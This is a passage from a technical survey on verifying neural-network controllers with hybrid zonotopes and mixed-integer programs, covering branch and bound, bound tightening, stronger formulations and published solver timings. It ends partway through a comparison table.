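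Convolutional networks, which process images, can be analyzed with the same kind of set. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, rewrite each convolution layer as an ordinary layer whose weights are mostly zero. Average pooling is already linear, and max pooling takes the largest of several numbers. The rewritten networks are large, so Zhang and Xu merge units to shrink them, which introduces a bounded error. Their analysis covers only the network, without a system for it to control.

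*Automated Functional Decomposition for Hybrid Zonotope Over-approximations with Application to LSTM Networks* (Glunt, Siefert and colleagues, 2025) treats a type of recurrent network with smooth units, which a hybrid zonotope can enclose but not represent exactly. Like OVERT, the method breaks the formulas into functions of one variable. It also looks for repeated terms, because enclosing each copy separately makes the set's description larger and the enclosure looser. In sin(x) + sin(x)², for example, the two copies of sin(x) could then take different values for the same x.

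These extensions widen what the method can represent, but the resulting MILPs still have to be solved. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verification tool that includes hybrid zonotopes, reports that these currently work only on small networks because the MILP is hard to solve.

### Three ways through time

One way to keep binary variables from accumulating over time steps is to replace the reachable set after each step with a simple shape that contains it, such as a box, and compute the next step from that box. Each program then covers one step and stays small. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, call this kind of query concrete, and they call a query symbolic if it unrolls several steps into a single program.

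The box contains states the system can't reach, and the next step moves those forward too. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees about the origin, and the starting set is a square centred there. After one step, the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. After another step, the true set is the original square again, but a computation that restarted from the box gives a box twice as wide as that square. After eight steps, the true set is again the original square, and the computed box is 16 times as wide. This is called the wrapping effect.

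Unrolling all eight steps into one program avoids the error because nothing is boxed until the end. But the program has eight times as many variables, and the worst-case running time of branch and bound is exponential in that number. With ten binaries per step and a horizon of five, restarting at every step means at most 5 × 2^10 = 5,120 combinations, while the unrolled program for the last step alone has 2^50, or about 10^15. These are worst cases, and a real system can have far fewer combinations, as the cart does with only eight.

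A mixed schedule unrolls a few steps at a time and encloses the set in a box only between these jumps. For the rotating square, boxing after every two steps adds no error, because a square turned by 90 degrees fits its box exactly. Real systems rarely have a jump length that works this well, and it isn't clear in advance how long the jumps should be. The OVERT group chose the lengths by hand, which Sidrane, in *Solving Difficult Reachability Problems in JuMP.jl*, calls impractical.

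Sidrane and Tumova automate the choice. The user sets a time budget, and the algorithm begins with a search phase that unrolls one step, then two, then three, each time from the starting set, until the estimated time for going further exceeds the budget. It then covers the rest of the horizon in jumps of about the length it has reached. If the horizon is ten and the search ends at four, six steps remain. The algorithm takes two jumps of three, because jumps of four and two would leave a short last jump and a loose final set. The search also keeps the early sets tight, which matters because early errors have the longest time to grow.

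The estimate assumes that a query's solving time is proportional to its number of steps. Sidrane and Tumova acknowledge that this is not strictly true, so they update the estimate as they go and stop any query that runs too long. When a solver stops partway through maximising the cart's position, it has found a reachable position and proved an upper limit on all reachable positions. The box must extend to that limit for early stopping to be safe, because a box that ended at the largest position found so far could leave out reachable states.

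They tried the algorithm on OVERT's model of a car, with two controllers. The true reachable sets are unknown, so they divided the total size of the computed boxes by that of boxes drawn around a million simulated samples. The tightest possible boxes would give a ratio close to 1.

| Controller | Schedule | Volume ratio | Width ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | One step at a time | 37.7 | 1.88 | 10.3 s |
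| 100 units | Chosen by hand | 4.90 | 1.31 | 400 s |
| 100 units | Automatic | 3.89 | 1.28 | 117 s |
| 200 units | One step at a time | 37.9 | 1.85 | 11.1 s |
| 200 units | Chosen by hand | 5.29 | 1.30 | 378 s |
| 200 units | Automatic | 4.43 | 1.29 | 131 s |

The volume ratios are large partly because errors in several dimensions multiply. Restarting at every step makes the boxes almost twice as wide as they should be, and the longer queries cut the excess width to about 30%. Doubling the number of units made little difference to the time, while the schedule changed it by a factor of more than ten. The automatic schedule also beat the hand-tuned one on a pendulum and on another standard test system, but only by 20 to 25%. A bigger budget usually gives tighter sets, but a short jump from a tight set can give a tighter result than a long jump from a loose one.

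### Trading binaries for precision

Relaxing some of a program's binaries can also make it smaller, without restarting. Each relaxed binary factor becomes continuous and can take any value between −1 and 1. In the two-interval example, this fills the gap, leaving one interval from −2.5 to 2.5. If the unsafe set runs from −1 to 1, the check proves safety with the exact set but is inconclusive with the relaxed one. The relaxed set always contains the original, so the check remains sound but is no longer complete.

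Zhang and Xu make the stronger claim that relaxing all the binaries in a set produced by their original method gives exactly its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it. This is true for a union of two convex pieces, but it can fail when a second unit cuts a set that already contains a binary. Suppose a layer has two units that both receive the same x between −1 and 1. Their outputs are always equal, so the true set is the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). After the method has processed only the first unit, the set consists of two segments, one from (0, −1) to (0, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Relaxing the binary fills in the triangle between them, which contains (0.5, 0). The second unit doesn't move this point, so the final relaxed set includes it although no x produces it. The relaxation still encloses the true set, but it isn't always the tightest convex enclosure.

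The relaxed set can still be a good approximation. In a one-step test on a four-dimensional model, its size error was 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the group's earlier approximation. But it took slightly longer to compute than the exact set, so relaxation had no benefit on a problem that small.

Relaxing every binary is seldom necessary. The 2026 method lets the user limit the number of binaries and keeps them for the units where relaxation would add the most area. For an unstable unit, whose input lies between a negative l and a positive u, relaxing the binary replaces the two segments of its graph with the triangle they span, which has area −lu/2. This area is 1 for a unit with inputs between −1 and 2, and 0.15 for one with inputs between −0.1 and 3, so the second is the better one to relax. Zhang and Xu rank all the unstable units by this area, across every layer and time step, and keep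 exact graphs for those with the largest areas. In the example with two carts, they computed the sets with a limit of nine binaries, which is exact, and again with a limit of two.

The score is a rule of thumb, since a large triangle may have little effect on the final set. But raising the limit never makes the set larger, because every unit that was exact before stays exact. Once the limit reaches the number of unstable units, the check is complete again.

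## How does a solver such as Gurobi search for the answer, and why do variable bounds matter so much?

Fixing every binary variable at 0 or 1 turns a MILP into an ordinary linear program, so a solver could answer a safety query with k binaries by solving 2^k linear programs. Gurobi instead uses branch and bound, which gives the same answer but can often rule out thousands of combinations by solving one linear program. Tighter bounds on each unit's input let it do this much more often.

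### Branch and bound

Take the toy system again. The state x starts between −1 and 2, the action is u = −1.5 ReLU(x), the next state is x' = x + u, and states at or below −1.2 are unsafe. Instead of asking whether x' can be −1.2 or less, we can look for the smallest possible x' and compare it with −1.2. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* describes how the search for such a minimum works:

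1. Let every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. The result is a linear program, the LP relaxation. It keeps all the MILP's solutions and adds others, so its minimum is never higher than the true one.
2. If every binary happens to come out as 0 or 1, this solution also solves the MILP and the search is over.
3. Otherwise, pick a binary with a fractional value and create two smaller problems, one with that binary fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1. These problems are nodes in a search tree.
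4. Solve the relaxation of each node and keep splitting. A node needs no more splitting if its relaxation has no solution, if its binaries all come out as 0 or 1, or if its minimum is no lower than that of the best true solution so far.

The solver keeps the best true solution found so far, called the incumbent. In a safety query, the incumbent describes a real trajectory of the system, so its x' is a reachable state. The solver also tracks a "best bound", the lowest minimum among the tree's current end nodes. No reachable state lies below this bound. The search ends when the incumbent's value equals the best bound.

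With M = 10, the toy's relaxation has a minimum of −7.75, at x = −1. The real controller does nothing there, because its unit is off. But δ = 0.45 loosens both upper limits on the unit's output y at once:

y ≤ −1 + 10 × 0.55 = 4.5

y ≤ 10 × 0.45 = 4.5

So the relaxation allows y = 4.5, which gives an action of −6.75 and a next state of −7.75. This is far below −1.2, so the relaxation doesn't prove the system safe, and the solver splits on δ. With δ = 0, the output is 0 and x' = x, which is at least −1. With δ = 1, the output is x and x' = −0.5x, which is also at least −1. The best bound therefore rises to −1, which proves the system safe after three linear programs.

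A safety query can stop before the solver finds the exact minimum, either when an incumbent at or below −1.2 provides a counterexample or when a best bound above −1.2 proves that no counterexample exists. Gurobi's *Parameter Reference* lists a setting, BestBdStop, that ends the search as soon as the best bound reaches a chosen value.

### One counterexample or every branch

Gokavarapu (2025) states in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* that a node contains a counterexample if and only if at least one of its children does. The solver can therefore stop as soon as it finds one counterexample, which with luck may take only a handful of nodes, but to prove safety it has to close every branch.

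If a query has 20 unstable units and no relaxation closes a node early, the tree has 2^20 end nodes, or about a million. A node that closes after five splits rules out 2^15 = 32,768 combinations. A proof of safety is fast when most branches close near the top of the tree, which requires relaxations that closely approximate the exact problem.

Solver developers Bonami and Achterberg (2023), in *Using Trained Machine Learning Predictors in Gurobi*, report that in practice the solver usually finds the best solution well before it proves the bound, which typically takes most of its time. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, make the same observation about verifying image classifiers.

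Someone who only wants a counterexample can skip the proof. *DCEmbed* (Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues, 2026) optimises over ReLU networks without binary variables for the units, by solving a series of approximations, each built around the previous solution. On a planning problem with many scenarios, this method reached the best solution about five times faster than Gurobi's neural-network package. A similar method might be good for finding unsafe trajectories, but it gives no lower bound, so failing to find one doesn't prove that the controller is safe.

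### Presolve, cuts, heuristics and parallel search

Modern solvers add other techniques to this basic search. One of them, presolve, simplifies the program before branching begins. In an example from Gurobi, two non-negative whole numbers a and b must satisfy 2a + 2b ≤ 1. Their sum is at most one half, so both must be 0 and the solver can remove them.

In a safety query, presolve can use the unsafe condition to tighten bounds. Suppose we add x' ≤ −1.2 to the toy program as a constraint, again with M = 10. Since x is at least −1, x − 1.5y ≤ −1.2 requires y to be at least 0.13. The constraint y ≤ 10δ then forces δ above 0, so δ = 1 and y = x. Now −0.5x ≤ −1.2 requires x ≥ 2.4, but x is at most 2, so the toy query is infeasible and the solver doesn't need to branch. Deductions this simple will make little progress in a program with several layers and steps.

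A cutting plane, or cut, is an additional inequality that every true solution satisfies but the relaxation's current solution does not. In the toy example, 1.5y ≤ x + 1 is a cut. It holds when the unit is off (y = 0 and x is at least −1) and when it is on (y = x and x is at most 2), but it excludes the false solution with x = −1 and y = 4.5. It also implies x' = x − 1.5y ≥ −1, so this cut alone proves safety. Gurobi adds only some of the possible cuts, because there are usually far too many to list and each one makes the linear programs slower to solve.

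Some specialised network verifiers have used cuts from a MILP solver, but *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) notes that on large networks the solver may not return any before time runs out. It instead infers cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. Gokavarapu describes a similar idea. If a search has proved that no counterexample has units 1 and 2 both on, δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1 holds for every counterexample, and the solver can use this inequality in all other branches.

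Heuristics are quick attempts to find a true solution, for instance by rounding binaries that are nearly 0 or 1 and solving the linear program again. They may find a counterexample early if the system is unsafe. If it is safe and the unsafe condition is one of the constraints, no solution exists and the time is wasted. In the minimisation version, heuristics can still help when the system is safe, because a good incumbent lets the solver discard more nodes.

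Parallel search assigns different nodes to different processor cores. This works well on large trees, but according to Gurobi there are few opportunities for parallelism at the first node. More cores are therefore most useful for queries with loose relaxations and many nodes. They can also run the queries for different time steps at the same time.

### What tight bounds do to the relaxation

Now replace M = 10 in the toy program with the exact bounds on the unit's input, −1 and 2:

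y ≤ x + (1 − δ)

y ≤ 2δ

Adding half of the second inequality to the first cancels the δ terms and leaves 1.5y ≤ x + 1, which is the cut from before. Because the tighter encoding already implies this cut, the relaxation has a minimum of −1, and a single linear program proves safety without branching. The calculation also serves as a certificate, since anyone can check it without rerunning the solver. Gokavarapu proposes storing such a certificate for every branch that a verifier closes.

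If both inequalities use the same constant M, its smallest valid value is 2, which gives a minimum of −1.75 and still forces the solver to branch.

The triangle described earlier for a relaxed unit has an area of 50 with bounds of −10 and 10, but only 1 with the exact bounds. Tight bounds may also show that a unit is stable, so it needs no binary variable. Very large constants can also cause numerical errors.

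Good bounds are harder to get over several time steps. Interval arithmetic ignores the connection between the state and the action, so after one step it gives the toy system a range of −4 to 2, as in the false alarm described earlier. It again allows the second action to be anywhere between −3 and 0, so while the true states stay between −1 and 0, the next two ranges are −7 to 2 and −10 to 2. These overly wide ranges also make the unit look unstable when it is actually off, so the program gets an unnecessary binary variable at each step after the first.

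### Ways to compute the bounds

Bound tightening means computing narrower ranges for the variables before solving the main program. Methods differ in how much of the network they analyze at once.

CROWN replaces each unit with one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound, then combines these bounds across the layers. For the toy unit, the upper bound is y ≤ (2/3)(x + 1), and the lower bound can be either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x. Substituting the upper bound into x' = x − 1.5y gives x' ≥ −1. Substituting the lower bound y ≥ x gives x' ≤ −0.5x, which is at most 0.5. The range is therefore −1 to 0.5, compared with −4 to 2 from interval arithmetic. The α-CROWN refinement allows any lower bound y ≥ αx with α between 0 and 1, and adjusts α to tighten the result. Here α = 2/3 gives x' ≤ 0, so the range of −1 to 0 is exact and the unit is stable in the second step. Some verifiers build their whole search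 on bounds like these and run it on graphics processors.

Linear programs can also compute these bounds. For each unit, the solver minimises and maximises the input over the LP relaxation of everything before it. Sosnin and Tsay note that α-CROWN gives the same bounds as these linear programs when fully converged. Solving the two problems as MILPs, without relaxing the binary variables, gives the exact range, but the MILPs for units late in the program may be almost as hard as the safety query. A compromise is to treat one layer at a time and take the previous layer's bounds as given, which keeps every problem small.

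| Method | Work per unit | Toy system's next state |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | A few additions | −4 to 2 |
| CROWN | Combining linear bounds | −1 to 0.5 |
| α-CROWN | The same, repeated to improve α | −1 to 0 |
| Linear programs | Two linear programs | −1 to 0 |
| Exact MILPs | Two MILPs | −1 to 0 |

On real controllers, methods that need less computation still give looser bounds than the exact method. Sosnin and Tsay followed a four-layer controller over three steps. A well-trained controller brings the system back towards its target, so the true ranges should shrink with time. Only the exact bounds shrank. All the others grew exponentially, though the tighter ones grew much more slowly than interval bounds.

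Gurobi also tightens bounds itself. Since version 10, it has tried to detect neural networks in the programs it receives. Bonami and Achterberg explain that units in the same layer appear in almost the same constraints, so a clustering algorithm can group them into layers. The solver can then tighten their bounds layer by layer with linear programs. Bonami and Achterberg tested this on 100 problems of finding a small change to an image that fools a classifier with 70 units in five layers, with a time limit of 300 seconds.

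| | Solved with basic bounds | Solved with exact bounds supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi 9.5 | 27% | 89% |
| Gurobi 10 | 88% | 90% |
| Gurobi 10, most aggressive tightening | 95% | 96% |

Supplying exact bounds to the old version helped about as much as upgrading to the new one, which suggests that the upgrade's benefit came mainly from the bounds. According to Gurobi's *OBBT* page, the default level of tightening is "rather moderate", so it may be worth raising for a difficult network. But on the smallest network in the same tests, with three layers of eight units, the aggressive setting made the solver slower. Tightening also has limits, since neither version solved any of 30 problems on classifiers with six layers of 500 units within 10,000 seconds.

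Bounds can also tighten during the search, because each split restricts the states under consideration. Solving two linear programs per unit at every node would usually take too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) therefore uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the region and tightens the bounds on hidden units with a faster calculation.

### Stronger formulations

Even with exact bounds, the big-M relaxation can be loose, because it depends only on a unit's total input. For example, suppose y = ReLU(a + b), with a and b both between −1 and 1. The total lies between −2 and 2, and the relaxation allows any y up to 1 + (a + b)/2. At a = 1 and b = −1, it allows an output of 1, but the correct output is 0.

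Two stronger inequalities hold for this unit:

y ≤ 1 + a

y ≤ 1 + b

The second inequality forces y to be 0 at that point. The big-M limit is the average of the two, so it is never tighter than the stricter one. The number of such inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The extended formulation captures them all, and its relaxation is the tightest possible for a single unit. However, it adds variables and constraints to each unit roughly in proportion to the unit's number of inputs, so every linear program in the search takes longer.

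Sosnin and Tsay also use a partitioned formulation, which splits a unit's weighted sum into P parts and treats each part as a single input. With P = 1, its relaxation is the same as big-M's, and with one part per input, it becomes the extended formulation. Between these extremes, a larger P generally gives a tighter relaxation but a larger model.

These formulations tighten one unit at a time, whereas *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (Glunt, Robbins and colleagues, 2025) considers the whole set. It calls a hybrid zonotope sharp if relaxing its binary variables gives exactly its convex hull. For a sharp set, one linear program would settle a safety query in which the unsafe set lies beyond a single straight boundary, because a linear expression has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull.

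Glunt and colleagues give a way to take unions that preserves sharpness, and show that linear maps preserve it too. Intersections don't always preserve it, and the compact constructions for ReLU networks use intersections to connect the units. In the earlier example of two units that receive the same x, the relaxation lets one output 0 and the other 0.5 when x = 0, even if each unit's description is sharp on its own.

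The reformulation-linearization technique can make any hybrid zonotope sharp. It multiplies the constraints by products of the binaries and replaces each product with a new variable. Products of more binaries give a tighter relaxation, and products of all of them give the convex hull. But the set's description can grow exponentially, so for a large network this moves the work from searching the set to building it.

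### How much tightening helped on 100 controllers

Sosnin and Tsay measured these trade-offs on a linear system with four state variables and two inputs. They trained 100 neural networks with six layers of ten units and 100 with a single layer of 60 units to imitate an MPC controller with a nine-step horizon. The starting states came from the largest set in which the MPC controller can always respect the limits.

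For each controller, they chose a random direction and computed how far the system could get in that direction after four steps. They repeated this with eight kinds of bounds, using Gurobi 10 with up to 32 threads and a limit of one hour. The relaxation gap in the table is the difference between the relaxation's optimum and the true one. These are the results for the six-layer controllers:

| Bounds | Relaxation gap | Time to compute bounds | Time to solve | Solved out of 100 |
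|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 2,217,424% | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 |
| CROWN | 463,992% | 1.35 s | 933 s | 73 |
| α-CROWN | 8,302% | 65 s | 572 s | 82 |
| One layer at a time | 66,960% | 1.65 s | 809 s | 76 |
| Linear programs, big-M | 5,016% | 9.4 s | 423 s | 86 |
| Linear programs, P = 2 | 4,168% | 38 s | 345 s | 86 |
| Linear programs, P = 4 | 3,134% | 85 s | 272 s | 96 |
| Exact MILPs | 40% | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 100 |

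The solver left 24 of the 100 controllers unsolved after an hour with interval bounds, and none with exact bounds. The average solving times cover only the controllers that every method solved, at most 73, so they leave out the hardest cases. If the averages covered all 100 controllers, the 24 failures alone, counted as one hour each, would add 864 seconds to the average for interval bounds.

Before the solver starts on the main program, it spends almost 19 minutes computing exact bounds, including the exact range of every state variable. If the safety limits apply to each variable separately, like the cart's limits on position and speed, these ranges already answer the query. The 5.7 seconds are the additional time needed to check one more direction.

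For a single direction, bounds from linear programs with P = 4 gave the lowest total time, about 357 seconds, compared with 1,132 for exact bounds. But bounds can be reused across directions, and based on the averages, exact bounds take less total time once there are four or more directions. Exact bounds were also the only ones that worked for every controller. Gurobi 10 does some tightening of its own, which may have helped even the runs with interval bounds, so the experiment probably understates how much bounds matter.

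The single-layer controllers gave a different result, although they also had 60 units. Every method solved all 100:

| Bounds | Time to compute bounds | Time to solve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.03 s | 63 s | 63 s |
| CROWN | 0.5 s | 76 s | 76 s |
| α-CROWN | 4.0 s | 50 s | 54 s |
| One layer at a time | 0.5 s | 65 s | 66 s |
| Linear programs, big-M | 3.6 s | 44 s | 47 s |
| Linear programs, P = 2 | 16 s | 33 s | 49 s |
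| Linear programs, P = 4 | 36 s | 30 s | 66 s |
| Exact MILPs | 431 s | 7.8 s | 439 s |

Here exact bounds took seven times as long in total as interval bounds, and they would save time overall only after about eight directions. The likely reason is that four steps of a single-layer controller make a program only four layers deep, compared with 24 for a six-layer controller, so errors in the bounds have fewer chances to build up.

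Sosnin and Tsay also looked for the largest difference between each network and the MPC controller it imitates, over a single step. Tightening the bounds helped less in this task. For the six-layer networks, exact bounds took only 5.5 seconds to compute. They reduced the average solving time from 1,238 to 885 seconds and raised the number solved from 67 to 73. For the single-layer networks, the number solved rose from 19 to 25. This program also has to represent the MPC controller, which needs its own binary variables, and better bounds on the network don't make that part easier to solve. Sosnin and Tsay still recommend the tightest bounds for this task, because computing them takes little time compared with solving the program.

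### Fewer binaries from the start

The direction of the optimisation can make some binaries unnecessary. In the toy program, maximising x' = x − 1.5y pushes y down until the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x stop it at the correct value, max(0, x), so δ isn't needed. Minimising x' pushes y up, so δ is needed. Xu and colleagues apply this to the last hidden layer, where each unstable unit needs a binary for either the minimum or the maximum of an output, but not both. This halves the total number of binaries for that layer across the two problems.

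This doesn't work for earlier layers, whose outputs also feed into other units. Xu and colleagues therefore treat each layer in turn as the last one while they compute its bounds. They compared their encoding with the standard one on ten sets of 100 image-classification problems, using Gurobi 11 and a limit of 2,000 seconds. Their encoding solved one to six more problems in each set, and its average time on the problems it solved was 10% to 34% lower. On seven hard problems with a longer limit, it cut the time by 21% to 61%. In a safety query over several steps, the saving in the main program would apply only to the last layer at the last step, but the same idea could speed up the computation of bounds.

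Changing the network may bring a larger gain. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, penalises wide interval bounds during training. In tests on standard mathematical functions, this cut Gurobi's solving times by up to four orders of magnitude. For a network with three layers of 25 units, a moderate penalty reduced the number of unstable units from 75 to between 32 and 43 on the two simpler functions. Gurobi took less than a second to optimise over most of the penalised networks for those functions, but it reached the 30-minute limit on the deepest networks trained without a penalty.

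A weak penalty reduced the networks' average error. The moderate penalty multiplied it by 0.9 to 1.75, depending on the network's depth, and one ten times stronger multiplied it by 3 to 11. These networks approximated formulas and didn't control anything, but training a network to imitate an MPC controller also means fitting examples, so the same penalty could be added there.

Tsay also tried penalising the relaxation gap directly. That almost eliminated the gap, but it left as many unstable units as before, and Gurobi still had to branch.

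## How long have these checks taken in published experiments?

Zhang and Xu recommend solvers such as Gurobi for "promising performance in both average solving time and wide ranges of solvable problems". The only source they cite there is Gurobi's manual, which isn't evidence about safety queries. Their own evidence is two small examples, the cart over two steps and a model of sideways motion with four state variables over one step.

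### Two small examples

Zhang and Xu compared six ways of computing the reachable sets for the cart. The error in this table is how much larger the final set is than the exact one, divided by the exact set's size.

| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid zonotopes | 0.146 s | 0 |
| List of convex pieces | 0.312 s | 0 |
| Linear programs | 0.032 s | 3.34 |
| Linear programs, starting set divided | 2.297 s | 0.23 |
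| Reach-SDP | 108.77 s | 0.79 |
| Reach-SDP, starting set divided | 5,222.91 s | 0.33 |

The exact method was faster than every approximate method except the plain linear programs, whose final set was more than four times the size of the true one. It was about 745 times as fast as Reach-SDP. But this problem was small, and the method can't stay this fast as networks grow, because the number of binary variables in this version can grow exponentially.

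Gurobi then took 0.016 seconds to solve the safety queries, while the older method's many linear programs took 0.063 seconds in MOSEK, another commercial solver. Zhang and Xu attribute the difference to solving a single MILP per step. That is plausible, but they changed the solver as well as the method, and when runs last a few hundredths of a second, setting up each problem may affect the time as much as the search does.

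In the four-dimensional example, computing the exact set took 0.062 seconds, compared with 0.110 seconds for the list of pieces. Zhang and Xu report no time for a safety query in this example. Two examples with at most four state variables and two steps are weak evidence for a claim about a wide range of problems.

### Eight steps of a pendulum

Akintunde and colleagues ran a more informative test in 2018, because they kept adding steps until the queries took minutes. Their system is a pendulum with a motor at its pivot. The state is the angle and the angular velocity, and the controller sets a torque between −2 and 2 every 0.05 seconds. The pendulum starts upright or up to π/64 (about 2.8 degrees) to the right, and it may be moving further right. The query is whether the angle can still be at least ε after n steps.

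A pendulum's motion involves a sine, so they trained small networks to imitate the nonlinear parts. The program therefore contains binary variables for the model as well as for the controller, and its answers apply to the imitation. Each step adds about 1,214 constraints and 973 variables, of which 246 are binary. These are the times for Gurobi 7.5.1 on a desktop computer:

| Steps | ε = π/70 | ε = π/100 | ε = π/200 | ε = π/500 |
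|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 s | 0.06 s | 0.06 s | 0.06 s |
| 2 | 0.26 s | 0.16 s | 0.16 s | 0.16 s |
| 3 | 0.68 s | 1.20 s | 0.35 s | 0.34 s |
| 4 | 1.54 s | 2.17 s | 1.69 s | 1.46 s |
| 5 | 8.19 s | 8.26 s | 7.42 s | 3.01 s |
| 6 | 20.29 s | 16.91 s | 17.06 s | 18.44 s |
| 7 | 38.49 s | 32.51 s | 69.95 s | 29.11 s |
| 8 | 77.42 s | 83.29 s | 149.81 s | 99.77 s |

Going from one step to eight makes the program eight times as large, but it takes roughly 1,300 to 2,500 times as long to solve. On average, each extra step about triples the time. This growth is much faster than linear but far slower than the worst case, in which each of the 246 binary variables added per step doubles the time.

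Eight steps cover 0.4 seconds of motion, so a full second would take twenty. If the time kept tripling with each step, the query for step 20 would take more than a year. If it only doubled from step 8 onwards, that query would take four to seven days. I wouldn't treat either number as a forecast, but they show how much the time depends on the growth rate.

Checking all eight steps takes 145 to 247 seconds in total, depending on ε, and the last step takes more than half of that time.

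Short queries can still be useful. In separate one-step tests of about 0.05 seconds each, Akintunde and colleagues found a state in which the pendulum is falling to the left and the controller pushes it slightly further left. The mirror-image query had no solution, so the controller doesn't make the corresponding mistake on the right. They suggest that biased training data may be the cause.

### Larger networks and longer look-ahead

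Schwan and colleagues timed a different task, finding the largest difference over a single time step between a network and the MPC controller it imitates. Their system is a power converter with two state variables (current and voltage), and they ran Gurobi 9.5 with 32 threads.

The times are plotted, not listed, and they grow exponentially with the number of hidden layers and with the number of units in each layer. For networks with four hidden layers, the time also rises as the MPC controller's prediction horizon increases from 5 steps to 20. A longer horizon adds inequalities to the controller's optimisation problem, each of which needs a binary variable.

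Schwan and colleagues conclude that deep networks are preferable to wide ones, because what a network can represent grows faster with added layers than with added units per layer. The timings alone don't establish this, since the experiment wasn't about the networks' accuracy. Sosnin and Tsay's later results with 60-unit networks support the advice for comparisons with MPC but suggest the opposite for reachability over four steps.

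Schwan and colleagues call the times "still manageable in practice" and contrast them with a statistical method that verifies stability by sampling. In 2018, Hertneck and colleagues needed roughly 500 hours to verify a learned controller of similar size that way, and only with a probability of 99%. The 500 hours come from a separate paper, so the two methods weren't timed on the same machine. Sampling also takes less time when a lower level of confidence will do, and its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of units, so it might be the only one of the two that finishes for a large network.

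### Timings from 2025 and 2026

*Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* shows unusually clearly how the time depends on the network, because everything else stays fixed. Each network has two inputs and two outputs and approximates a simple formula. Gurobi checks whether any input in a square can produce an output in a square unsafe set. Training pushes the outputs away from the unsafe set, and Gurobi repeats the check every five iterations.

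| Hidden layers | Time per query |
|---|---|
| 10 units | 0.004 s |
| 20 units | 0.007 s |
| 30 units | 0.008 s |
| 60 units | 0.026 s |
| 120 units | 0.101 s |
| 240 units | 0.317 s |
| 120 + 120 units | 0.423 s |
| 80 + 80 + 80 units | 1.396 s |

The paper describes these short times as surprising, given the worst case, and suggests that optimisations inside Gurobi may explain them. The geometry probably helps too. In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the input plane. 240 such lines divide the plane into at most 28,921 regions, so nearly all of the 2^240 combinations of binary values are impossible.

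The last three networks in the table all have 240 units, but the three-layer network took more than four times as long as the single-layer one. Training on each ended after five iterations, so each time is a single measurement.

Two further examples in the same paper involve control. In one, a controller with three units steers a cart, and the query checks whether every state in a safe region is still in that region one step later. If so, the cart stays there at every later step, so a one-step query covers an unlimited horizon. Each query took about 0.016 seconds. The awkwardly shaped unsafe set accounts for 22 of the binary variables, compared with three for the network.

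The other example is a car that parks by drifting sideways. One network with 20 units chooses the manoeuvre, and another with 24 predicts where the car will be at any given time. Since time is an input to the second network, one program covers the whole manoeuvre. Each query took 0.039 seconds. The guarantee depends on an estimate of the prediction error obtained by sampling.

In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) tested three larger systems with nonlinear dynamics: a cart on a spring, steered by a rotating weight; a simple model of a car; and an aircraft that has to control its orientation. They trained a small, a medium and a large controller for each system.

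The experiments first used forward analysis with OvertPoly's method, then a combination of forward and backward analysis called FaBRIC. For the car, FaBRIC computes the reachable sets forward for the first 47 of the 50 steps and works backward from the unsafe set to find all states that could enter it within the remaining three. If the forward sets avoid the unsafe set and the last one also avoids the backward sets, the car is safe over all 50 steps.

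| System | Hidden units | Forward only | FaBRIC, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart on a spring, 20 steps | 150 | 2.0 s | 6.4 s |
| | 300 | 2.2 s | 6.6 s |
| | 600 | 3.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Car, 50 steps | 250 | 1,303 s | 292 s |
| | 500 | 1,158 s | 260 s |
| | 1,000 | 2,928 s | 409 s |
| Aircraft, 10 steps | 96 | 6,980 s | 4,001 s |
| | 192 | 5,823 s | 3,459 s |
| | 384 | 7,223 s | 4,182 s |

For the car, replacing the last three forward steps with three backward ones cut the time to between a seventh and a quarter of the forward-only time. If the first 47 steps took about as long in both runs, the last three forward steps must have used most of the time. On the cart, an easy problem, the backward computation took more time than it saved. The forward-only times also include checking a second property, that the system reaches its goal. FaBRIC needs another run to check this. With both runs included,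 FaBRIC is still two to three times as fast on the car but slower on the aircraft.

The number of units does not predict the times in this table well. The aircraft's largest controller has four times as many units as its smallest, but the forward analysis took only 3% longer. The dynamics seem to matter more. The cart's equations contain a single sine, while the aircraft has six state variables and many products between them. The program needs binary variables to enclose those products. The aircraft's starting set is also much wider than the other two.

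All these results are enclosures, not exact sets. Akinwande and colleagues stop each call to the solver after ten minutes and use the best bound it has proved by then. A hard program therefore produces a looser box rather than a failure, so they have no failure count to report.

Zhang and Xu (2025) applied hybrid zonotopes to much larger image classifiers, also by giving up exactness. They merged units in a network of about 62,000 until fewer than 4,000 remained, and computing an enclosure of the outputs then took 3.19 seconds on average. On two smaller classifiers of handwritten digits, their method took between 0.5 and 3.6 seconds per image, two to five times as long as α-CROWN. Both methods verified the same share of images for the smallest changes to the images, while the hybrid zonotopes verified 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points more for the largest changes.

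### The timings side by side

The next table collects the results for controllers. Sosnin and Tsay's row is the one with exact bounds and six-layer networks.

| Source | System | State variables | Hidden units | Steps | Gurobi version | Time | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | Cart | 2 | 15 | 2 | Not stated | 0.146 s for the sets, 0.016 s for the queries | Yes |
| Zhang and Xu | Sideways motion | 4 | Not stated | 1 | Not stated | 0.062 s for the set | Yes |
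| Akintunde and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | 246 binaries per step, including the model | 8 | 7.5.1 | 77–150 s | 4 of 4 |
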